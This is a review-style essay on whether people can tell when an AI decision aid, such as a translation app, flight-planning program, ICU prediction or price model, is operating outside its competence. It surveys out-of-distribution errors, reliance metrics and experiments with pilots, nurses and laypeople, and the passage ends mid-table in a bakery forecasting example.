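# Whether people can recognize when an AI aid is operating outside its competence

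## What it means for an AI aid to be outside its competence

An AI aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or answer that the person can accept, change or reject. Examples include a credit-scoring tool used by a loan officer and a chatbot that answers tax questions. Such systems can be accurate on average but do badly on some kinds of cases, often those on which their developers had little data. In lending, hiring and healthcare, researchers and policymakers have often responded by asking that a person make the final decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that this arrangement assumes people can correct the system's failures. To do that, people need some way to tell which cases the aid handles badly.

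Suppose a woman who has moved abroad uses a translation app for letters from her bank, landlord and tax office, and for months it gets nearly all of them right. One day a neighbour texts her in local slang. The app's translation is as fluent as usual but means roughly the opposite of what the neighbour wrote. She might doubt it because the text looked odd. But judging by oddness, she might also doubt a correct translation of an oddly worded tax letter, or accept a wrong translation of a lease clause that looked like all the others.

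### Strange inputs and wrong answers

Developers build most current aids by machine learning. They give a program many examples with the right answers, and the program adjusts itself until it reproduces those answers. The training distribution is the pattern the examples come from, meaning which kinds of case occur and how often. A new case from the same pattern is in distribution, and a case unlike the training examples is out of distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents, which stays in distribution when it translates new United Nations documents but not when it translates other kinds of text. The boundary depends on the use, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the distribution to be defined for each application.

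Cases can depart from the training distribution in different ways. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the probability of each kind of input, while P(Y|X), the probability of each correct answer given the input, stays the same. The neighbour's slang fits this definition because the mix of sentences changes but the meaning of each sentence does not. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from search engine queries, and it stopped working because the link between the searches and the illness changed. The searches may not have looked unusual. A translation app would fail in the same way on a word that changes from an insult into slang praise, an example in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

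An aid can still be right when its inputs differ from its training data. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, covariate shift does not harm a model whose estimate of P(Y|X) is very accurate. But most models only approximate that relation over the range of their data, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve, and the approximation gets worse as the inputs move away from that range.

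Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish a model's scope, which is the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer, from the set of inputs that resemble its training data. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that names the object in a small photograph. It is right on 93.7% of the original test photographs, and its accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as they brighten the pictures in steps. The pictures already differ from the training data at the first step, yet the classifier still gets most of them right, and it gets some right even at the brightest step. It also gets some unaltered photographs wrong, including 127 of the 50,000 it was trained on. The brightness at which the pictures count as out of distribution is an arbitrary choice.

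They then tested how much a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would help. (Real detectors give each input a score that estimates how unlike the training data it is.) They had assembled the test sets themselves, so they knew which images came from outside and could simulate a detector that rejects exactly those. When the outside images showed objects for which the classifier had no label, even this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because it missed the errors on ordinary images. When the outside images had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had right.

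Errors on ordinary cases are harder for a user to recognize, because nothing about the case looks unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a model that never learned one particular traffic sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall score. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project that sorted tissue samples into healthy and diseased with great success until new samples arrived. The pathologists had photographed the healthy samples with light from the left and the diseased ones with light from the right, and the classifier had learned to detect the direction of the light. A pathologist would have had no reason to find the new samples strange.

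Model scope in this strict sense is too fine a measure for judging users. If an aid is right on 95% of a bank's ordinary letters, nobody would say that it is outside its competence on the other 5%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) loosens the idea to the region in which a model is acceptably accurate. Similarly, an aid is outside its competence on a case, or a kind of case, on which it is much less accurate than on its usual cases, whatever the reason. Being out of distribution is one common reason.

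### Why language models make the distribution hard to find

Researchers can at least list the training images for a classifier of small photographs, but they usually can't list the training data for a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from an enormous body of text. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing such models, notes that these data are often inaccessible or too large to explore. As a result, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers who test a model on supposedly unfamiliar questions often cannot tell whether the questions are unfamiliar to that model. A second survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), adds that free-form output makes it even harder to define what is outside a model's range. A picture of a frog is plainly outside the range of a cat-and-dog classifier, because the classifier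 has no label for it, but a language model can write a reply to anything, so its range has no such limit.

Researchers who want a clear example of a model operating outside its competence have to create one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 and presumably free of typos. A model trained only on these stories, letter by letter, has seen essentially no typos, so a story with typos is out of distribution for it. Researchers can't identify out-of-distribution inputs this clearly for the models that people use at work.

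Nobody can say with confidence what a language model's training distribution was, so its competence has to be defined by its accuracy on each kind of task, which can be measured. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that language models can get worse abruptly when the text moves to another language or to highly specialized jargon. Among tasks that look equally hard to people, a model can do some and not others, and the uneven boundary between them is called the jagged frontier.

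### What recognition is worth

An invented example shows how much a user could gain from knowing where an aid fails, and how easily she could lose by acting on a poor guess about where it fails. Of 100 cases, 90 are familiar to the aid and 10 are not. The aid is right on 95% of the familiar cases and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The user, working alone, is right on 75% of each.

If she always follows the aid, she can expect 90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.40 = 89.5 correct decisions in a hundred. If she recognizes every unfamiliar case and uses her own judgement on those, while following the aid on the rest, she can expect 85.5 + 7.5 = 93, a gain of 3.5. This would be complementary performance, meaning that person and aid together are more accurate than either alone.

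Now let her recognition be imperfect. She overrides the aid, putting her own judgement in place of its answer, on a share h of the unfamiliar cases and a share f of the familiar ones. Within each group she picks cases without knowing which answers are wrong. Every override on an unfamiliar case raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.40 to 0.75, so the ten of them contribute 3.5h. Every override on a familiar case lowers it from 0.95 to 0.75, and there are ninety, which costs 18f:

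expected number correct = 89.5 + 3.5h − 18f

Overriding pays only if 3.5h is larger than 18f, that is, if h is more than about 5.1 times f.

| Share of unfamiliar cases overridden (h) | Share of familiar cases overridden (f) | Expected number correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 89.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 93.0 |
| 80% | 5% | 91.4 |
| 40% | 10% | 89.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 86.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 75.0 |

The person in the fourth row is four times as likely to override the aid where it is weak, but she would still do better if she always followed it. Even someone who recognizes every unfamiliar case does worse than if she always followed the aid, if she also overrides it on more than 19% of the familiar ones. Weak recognition can be worse than none because there are so many familiar cases and the aid is so good at them.

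The threshold depends on the proportion of unfamiliar cases. With 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar cases and the same accuracies, overriding increases the number of correct answers whenever h is more than 0.57 times f, so even overriding at random helps. The aid alone would get 67.5 right and the person alone 75, so a user who ignored the aid altogether would seem to be a good judge of its limits. An experiment with many unfamiliar cases can therefore report gains from overriding that would become losses where such cases are rare.

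The opposite design leaves out cases outside the aid's competence, so it cannot test whether people recognize them. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) observe in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that experimenters usually split one dataset at random, train the aid on one part and test people on the other, so all test cases are in distribution. In the example, this leaves only the 90 familiar cases, where a person who cannot spot individual errors gains nothing by overriding the aid. Liu and colleagues suspect this partly explains why people with an aid so seldom outperform the aid alone in published experiments.

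An aid could in principle sort the cases itself by attaching a confidence to each answer. These confidences are calibrated if they match how often the aid is right, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. Calibration over a whole set of cases is not enough, however. If the aid in the example attached 89.5% to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated over the hundred cases, yet its confidence would not help the user tell them apart. The user needs to see 95% on the familiar cases and 40% on the others, but both *Safeguarding Large Language Models* and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* report that neural networks often give overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution inputs.

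### How experimenters measure recognition

The most direct measure compares reliance, or how far people's final decisions follow the aid, on cases like those it was trained on and on unfamiliar cases. If people follow the aid equally often on both, they either have not recognized the difference or have not acted on it. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, mention an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on the aid even more on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate.

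Counting how often the final decision matches the aid's answer can be a misleading measure of reliance, though. Suppose the cases in the example are yes-or-no questions, the person's errors are independent of the aid's, and she never looks at the aid. Her answers will still match the aid's on 72.5% of familiar cases and 45% of unfamiliar ones. This 27.5-point gap appears without her recognizing anything about the aid's competence, because a person who is mostly right will agree less often with an aid that is mostly wrong.

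Many experimenters ask participants for a first answer, show them the aid's advice, then ask for a final answer. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because reliance cannot be inferred when the two already match (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), and 20 of them used such a procedure. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions have no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have made it.

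Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, as when a person gives up a correct answer for incorrect advice. Nine of the 22 studies report relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep their answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Ten report relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to the advice when it is right and their first answer is wrong. Experimenters need both measures because a person can score well on self-reliance by rarely changing her answer, or on AI reliance by usually following the advice, whether or not the advice is right.

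These measures sort cases by whether the advice was right. To measure whether people recognize the limits of an aid's competence, researchers also need to sort cases by kind, because a user who happens to know the correct answer can reject wrong advice without knowing where the aid is weak. Someone who does know where it is weak will also reject some right advice there, four cases in ten in the example, which is reasonable if she cannot tell those four from the other six.

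Final accuracy is the most common measure (16 of the 22 studies), but on its own it is a poor guide to recognition. Schoeffer and colleagues write it as the sum of correct adherence and correct overrides, and show that it can rise merely because people follow the aid more. The person in the table who overrides 20% of the aid's answers, right or wrong, gets 86.6 right. If she were persuaded to stop overriding, perhaps by an impressive explanation next to each answer, she would get 89.5 right without being any better at telling good advice from bad.

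Her case also illustrates a puzzle that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find in the literature. Of her 13.4 expected errors, 8.4 come from following wrong advice, so a count of errors suggests that she relies on the aid too much. Yet she would make only 10.5 errors by relying on it always. Guo and colleagues conclude that one has to separate how often people follow the aid from how well they choose the occasions. They define the level of reliance as

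γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

where a is the final decision, y^AI the aid's recommendation and y^H the person's own. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. One part of the shortfall, the reliance loss, comes from following the aid too often or too seldom. The other part, the discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases, and it is what remains when the ideal decision-maker has to follow the aid exactly as often as the real one does. For the question of recognition the discrimination loss is the more telling of the two. In the example, ten overrides can lead to 93 correct decisions if they all fall on unfamiliar cases, or to about 88 if they fall anywhere.

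Asking people how much they trust the aid is much easier than measuring how much they rely on it, and 20 of the 22 studies included some subjective measure, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. But trust is an attitude, and it does not always match people's behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with an AI system, stated trust correlated only moderately with following the advice (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics in AI answers but still relied on AI heavily.

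In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's answers rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Some people who seem not to recognize bad advice may therefore suspect it is bad and follow it anyway. Researchers need to measure both people's beliefs and their behaviour to detect this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations show what users typed next but little about their beliefs or later decisions.

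### When users never learn whether the aid was right

The woman with the translation app may hear from her neighbour that she misunderstood. Many users of AI aids get no such correction. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give several reasons. Designers may not tell users how accurate the aid is. Advice on long-term investment or matchmaking may take a long time to judge. And a decision can prevent anyone from seeing the outcome that would test the advice, as when a college turns an applicant away and never sees how that applicant would have done.

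Errors are easier to correct when users can see them. Lai and colleagues deployed a model on a Reddit forum to report comments it classed as toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were false alarms. Toxic comments that the model missed would have been much harder to notice.

Without feedback on whether an AI aid is right, people judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin asked participants to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, first alone and then with an aid's prediction. The first 20 tasks were ones people tend to feel confident about, and the aid matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. Participants never learned whether the aid was right. On the next ten tasks, how much they relied on the aid depended on how often it had agreed with them. A user who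 judges an aid this way will rely on one that shares her mistakes and discount one that could correct them.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the aid had been over the first 20 tasks, and their reliance then mostly followed that figure. But an overall figure averages over different kinds of case, so someone who learns that the aid in the 100-case example is right 89.5% of the time still doesn't know which kinds it gets wrong. A complete record would also take some work to interpret, because 6 of the expected 10.5 errors are on unfamiliar cases and the other 4.5 are scattered among 90 cases on which she should keep following the aid.

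## Professionals given bad advice by expert systems and patient monitors

Professionals may need less feedback than other users to judge an aid, because they know the subject. A pilot can check a computer's route that runs close to a thunderstorm against what she knows about thunderstorms, even if nobody has told her how accurate the computer is.

Designers of expert systems in the 1980s relied on users to recognize when a system was operating outside its competence. An expert system is a program meant to reproduce a human specialist's judgement. In the rule-based kind, developers question the specialist and write down her knowledge as if-then rules. A car-repair system might contain the rule that if the engine doesn't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat. A corroded battery cable can cause the same symptoms. If the developers never thought of cables, the system will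 diagnose a flat battery in that car too, and its answer will look as definite as any other.

Engineers call this weakness brittleness. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) say it arises because designers cannot anticipate every situation in which people will use a system. They add that the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. These programs were not trained on examples, so the limits of their competence depend on what the designers knew and what they chose to simplify, rather than on a training distribution.

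In *Cognitive Technologies*, David Woods (1985), an engineer at the Westinghouse research centre, describes a typical session in which the program asks for data, the user supplies them, the program offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user therefore has to filter out the program's bad solutions. Woods doubted this safeguard and wrote that very little was known about how well people do this. He proposed measuring separately how well people tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and how much evidence they need before they reject one. Guo and colleagues later made a similar separation between discrimination and the level of reliance.

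Woods also asked what cues people might use to recognize a bad answer. The user might notice that an answer looks odd for that type of problem, or remember that the program usually fails in such situations, but only if she has seen it fail. She could also solve the whole problem herself and compare answers, but then the program saves her no work. Even if she recognizes a bad answer, she may never override the computer if she is responsible for the outcome and the consequences of overriding it wrongly would be too serious for her.

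He also worried that people often settle on one explanation early and stop considering alternatives. He asked whether a machine that offers its own solution would broaden their search or narrow it further. He preferred programs that comment on a plan the person has already made, because he thought a program should help people reach their own decisions.

### Pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how a computer's suggestions affect experts' own planning. The participants were 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide how an aircraft in flight should respond to bad weather ahead. The pilots could see current and forecast weather on a map and compare the fuel and time that different routes would need.

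Ten pilots used a drawing version of the program, in which they sketched routes on the map and the computer filled in details such as altitude, fuel and arrival time. Another ten had an on-request version, which also let them ask the computer for the shortest route that kept turbulence and precipitation within limits they set. The last ten had an automatic version, which included both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began. The computer chose that route to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

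All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered over a large area, was the test of brittleness. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, although summer storms in Texas change quickly and these two might have merged. The researchers judged this a poor route and considered a western one more reasonable. They had built the case from real weather data, so it would not have looked strange to a pilot. Pilots could find fault with the suggestion just by applying their ordinary knowledge that forecasts can be wrong.

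Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three with the on-request version and one with the drawing version. So six of the ten who saw the bad suggestion at the start decided against it. The number who recognized the problem may be different. One pilot who accepted the suggestion said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Some pilots in the on-request group may not have had to reject the eastern route, because the program proposed the western one to anyone who allowed light turbulence and precipitation.

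*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a report on the same experiment, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design had made no difference, randomly dividing these 20 pilots into two groups of ten would split the five who flew east at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. Case 3 alone is weak evidence that the automatic suggestion led pilots to choose a poor route.

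### What the suggestion changed

Case 1, where every pilot chose to fly north of a line of storms, provides stronger evidence. In each group that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took the one it proposed. Of the ten pilots who drew their own, only two chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storm (p < 0.004 for the difference between the groups).

Layton and colleagues had asked the pilots to think aloud, so they could partly reconstruct why the groups chose differently. A pilot who drew his own route had to build it one leg at a time. When he had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north, he enlarged that part of the map and saw that the direct leg ran close to the forecast storm. This led him to consider that the storm might move farther than predicted. Of the 20 pilots in the other groups, 18 looked at the computer's whole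 route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. They were right in this case, so their lighter check did no harm. The researchers admit that they made the same oversight when they designed the case, since they had not predicted that pilots would want to stay farther north.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one general direction, and how many chose the computer's route. The computer never suggested that route to the drawing group.

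| Version | Case 1: explored several directions | Case 1: chose the computer's route | Case 3: explored several directions | Case 3: chose the poor eastern route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| On request | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

In Case 1, the pilots with access to suggestions explored less, as Woods had feared. In Case 3, the automatic group explored the most (p < 0.022). Nearly all of them compared the suggested route with one in another direction, but four still chose the bad suggestion.

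Several of these pilots had found the western route themselves but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. Having no other plausible route, they went back to the eastern one and showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around it was. They had judged their own alternative much more strictly than the computer's proposal. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide a designer. These pilots did rely on bad advice, but a designer who assumed they had accepted it blindly might try to make them look at more routes, which nine of the ten were already doing.

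A pilot can also make this mistake without a suggestion. The one pilot in the drawing group who flew east chose each waypoint by looking only at the weather near the next leg, and he ended up between the same two storms. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

Pilots who drew their own routes also lost the benefit of the computer's good suggestions. In Case 2, a northern route had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the drawing group went south, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer, while 19 of the 20 who could see suggestions went north. Three pilots in the drawing group never opened the wind map. In Case 3, another pilot in that group flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

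The order of the cases limits what one can conclude about recognition. The computer had given reasonable routes in both cases before Case 3, so the pilots could not have used the cue that Woods suggested, memory of past failures. Pilots who had used the program for a year and seen several bad routes might have done better.

Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggest a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm, similar to the alerts researchers later gave physicians. But they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

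### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

With a critiquing system, the person solves all or part of the problem first and the program then comments on the result, which is the order Woods preferred. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested such a system with medical technologists. Before a blood transfusion, technologists may have to find out which antibodies a patient has, because some can attack the donor's red cells. They test the patient's blood against cells of known types and rule out antibodies that don't fit the pattern of reactions. Over four cases, the technologists who used the system misdiagnosed significantly less often than a group without an aid (p < 0.000005).

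This is strong evidence that the comments helped. It does not show that advice is safer when it comes after the person's own judgement, because the comparison group received no advice. Testing that would require another group that got the program's answer first.

The flight-planning experiment can't settle the matter either, because no version of the system commented on a finished plan. The closest comparison is between pilots who saw a route immediately and pilots who could ask for one when they were ready. In Case 3, four pilots in the first group and three in the second chose the bad route, but with ten pilots per group, a difference of one is too small to mean anything. Smith and colleagues, who analysed 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots, conclude that a recommendation early in a person's own evaluation can have a significant effect on how that person assesses the situation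 and the alternatives. This doesn't show that a later comment would leave the person's own check intact.

There is still a reasonable argument for giving the program's advice after the technologist has reached her own conclusion. Suppose her patient has a rare pattern of reactions that the program's rules leave out. If the program gives its answer first, she starts with a wrong answer and has to find a reason to doubt it. If she works first and the program wrongly flags her conclusion, she has her own reasoning to set against the warning. If the program fails to flag a mistake of hers, she is no worse off than she would have been alone, unless she takes the lack of a warning as confirmation.

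But forming an answer before seeing the advice could also make good advice less useful. Schoeffer and colleagues pointed out that people may cling to a first answer. A technologist who has already settled on a diagnosis may dismiss a correct objection. A fair test would give the same advice before or after the person's own attempt and report the results separately for cases within and beyond the program's knowledge.

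### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Case 3 was a single case, so it can't show how people's performance changes as an aid gets better or worse. Woods later worked on a method that can, called Joint Activity Testing. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) used it in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* to evaluate AI aids together with the people who use them. The method includes cases on which the aid does well, moderately and badly, and measures people's performance at each level, so that good results on some cases can't hide bad results on others.

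*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' account, for general readers, of an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants worked without an aid, with the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with a display of vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data, or with both the percentage and the marks.

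Participants did 53% to 67% better with the aid than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are changes in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases, relative to how well they did so on their own. Suppose that, unaided, they would rate their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others on average, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A decline of 100% would close it, and one of 120% would reverse it, so that they were slightly more worried about the patients in less danger.

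According to the researchers, the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses without it handled easily, so the nurses had the knowledge to correct it. Yet when a misleading prediction accompanied one of these routine cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and they reject the idea that participants made too little effort or knowingly left the decision to the AI. Such a change would fit the pilots' uneven scrutiny of the two routes, although a rating from 1 to 10 is much weaker evidence of someone's reasoning than the pilots' spoken thoughts. More charitably, a nurse who raises her rating from 3 to 6 because of a high prediction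 may be weighing two sources of evidence sensibly. If she has no idea that the aid is weak on this kind of patient, it is reasonable for her to give its prediction some weight.

Woods had earlier recommended that programs remind people of relevant information and leave them to find the solution. Marking the vital signs without giving a prediction partly tests this advice. Like the predictions, the marks alone helped when the AI did well and harmed when it did badly, but their effect was smaller. Adding the marks to the percentage made no significant difference, so participants were not much better at catching a misleading prediction when they could also see which data the AI had marked as relevant.

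The figures for accurate and misleading predictions describe the extremes of the range, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether the aid would help on a typical night. If those extremes were the only cases, the gains and losses would cancel out when roughly a third of the predictions were misleading. If fewer were misleading, nurses would do better on average but still do very badly on the misleading cases. AI Frontiers warns against judging such systems by their average performance because frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster.

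Nearly all the participants were students, and the dozen licensed nurses were too few to show how much protection experience gives. The researchers state that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an aid's mistakes. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relation between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience, though with only 30 pilots they could have missed a modest one.

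## Numerical predictions for unusual apartments and other outliers

When an aid predicts a number, such as a price or a sales forecast, users can adjust it by any amount instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Users who can tell where the aid is weak should correct it more there than elsewhere, so experimenters can look for recognition by comparing the sizes of people's corrections.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants in the United States. The participants were laypeople who predicted what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with a model's prediction to help them. The experiments tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works, as many researchers hope.

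### An apartment with three bathrooms

The model was a linear regression, which starts from a fixed amount and adds a set sum for each unit of each feature. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, and each square foot added a smaller sum. The model explained 82% of the variation in sale prices.

Some participants saw a clear version of the model, which displayed these sums, and others saw a black-box version, which showed only which features went into it. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. They chose the sums and apartments so that, with one exception, the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same rounded predictions. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

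In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and predicted the price themselves. The first ten had ordinary features, but the last two were unusual, and the model priced them much too high. The researchers put these two at the end because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. Like the pilots in Case 3, these participants could not rely on memories of the aid's large failures.

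The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model valued it at $1.5 million, which is $700,000 more than it would have valued the same apartment with one bathroom. The model is linear, so it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, even when an extra one takes up space that a buyer would want for something else.

Participants who saw a clear model stayed closer to its prediction for this apartment than those who saw a black box (p = 0.003). Those who saw the clear two-feature model answered $1.48 million on average, only about $20,000 below its prediction, even though the cause of the error, $350,000 per bathroom, was on their screens.

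Seeing the model's workings helped people predict its output, and those shown the clear two-feature model did this far better than anyone else. But someone can know that three bathrooms will add $1,050,000 to a prediction without questioning whether they should add that much.

On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions. The ranking was reversed on the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model were the most accurate, followed by people with one, and then the model itself. People with the model corrected its prediction, but not enough to offset the effect of seeing it. The nursing students had a similar problem with patients they could have judged well on their own. However, one apartment is weak evidence of what laypeople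 know about property, because anyone inclined to guess low would have come closer to its price.

For this second apartment, participants who saw the clear model did not follow its prediction significantly more closely than the black-box groups did, but their own answers were less accurate (p < 0.001). One possible reason for this mixed result is that the researchers measured how closely people followed the model by the absolute distance between their answer and its prediction, so an answer above the prediction counted the same as one equally far below it. In their last experiment, they switched to a measure that distinguishes the two cases.

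New York prices might have confused people who live elsewhere, so for the second experiment Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided them by ten to match typical American prices. They recruited 750 new participants, and the main results were the same. The model now predicted a price of $150,000 for the three-bathroom apartment, and the group with the clear two-feature model estimated $146,000 on average.

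### Why the clear model did harm

The third experiment, with 999 people, gave a different result. Participants first priced all twelve apartments on their own. Only then did they meet the model and revise their answers. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

w = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so w is 0.5. This time people with a clear model corrected the errors on the two unusual apartments about as well as people with a black box.

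The researchers offer two explanations, information overload and anchoring. A screen full of numbers may draw attention away from the odd features. People who had already priced every apartment themselves had looked at those features before any model appeared. Anchoring is the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people made their own prediction while their guess about the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those with a clear model had correctly guessed that it would predict a high price, while those with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

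If so, some of the people who did better with a black box had overestimated the aid. They expected a more sensible prediction than it made, and this happened to give them a more reasonable number to consider. The actual prediction may also have surprised them and given them a reason to look again. Their larger corrections don't show that they understood the model's limits.

In the third experiment, people made their own predictions before seeing the model's, much like a technologist who reaches her own diagnosis before a program comments on it. The harm from the clear model disappeared. Predicting first could have caused this, but so could the changes to the practice round, which had three apartments instead of ten and did not include the model. The experiment had no group that saw the model first, so we can't tell whether predicting first made the difference.

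A smaller trial conducted during planning for the third experiment suggests that making an estimate before seeing an aid's prediction may protect people less as they get used to the aid. For each apartment, participants gave a first estimate, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Among those with the clear two-feature model, first estimates moved closer to its predictions over successive apartments (p < 0.001), probably because participants had picked up its way of pricing. This helps with ordinary apartments, but a person who has learned to add $350,000 per bathroom will do so for the 726-square-foot apartment too, and the model's agreement will then look like independent confirmation.

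### A message about the odd features

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 800 new participants and used only the two-feature model. They no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, so that guess could not act as an anchor. On the unusual apartments, about half of the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One of these apartments was the 726-square-foot one, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

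Without the message, people with the clear model again made smaller corrections than people with the black box, on both apartments (p < 0.001). Nobody had made a guess, so anchoring on one can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people lowered their answers significantly further below the model's predictions, and the clear-model and black-box groups no longer differed significantly.

This fits the idea that people with the clear model had overlooked the layout. If the main cause were instead that a price looks justified when people can see how it adds up, a message about bathrooms should have left some of the difference in place, because people could still see the calculation. But the researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so the evidence for overload is indirect.

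The message did not say that the model was wrong or whether its prediction was too high or too low. People already knew enough to work out that such an apartment should cost less than $1.5 million, but they did so only when prompted.

The experiment favored the warning message in two ways. The message appeared only where the model had made a large error, whereas a real warning would also appear on unusual cases that the aid gets right. Also, neither apartment had ever sold, so there was no true price to compare with the answers. The researchers counted a larger correction as a better one, and they could not have said that a participant who valued one of the apartments at $300,000 had corrected too much.

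### Correcting every prediction by the same amount

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues measured how far people's predictions were from the best possible prediction, so a correction to the aid could be too large as well as too small. They call in-distribution cases inliers and out-of-distribution cases outliers. They hypothesized that people are prone to naive adjusting, which means correcting the aid by amounts that are too similar for inliers and outliers.

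Suppose an aid forecasts how many loaves a bakery will sell. Its forecasts are 10 loaves too low on ordinary days and 60 too low on street festival days, which are rare in its training data. The baker has noticed that the forecasts run low, so she adds 35 loaves to each one. The table compares her errors with those from three other ways of correcting the forecasts.

| | No correction | Adds 35 every day | Adds 10 every day | Adds 10 or 60 as needed |
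| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Festival day | 60 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
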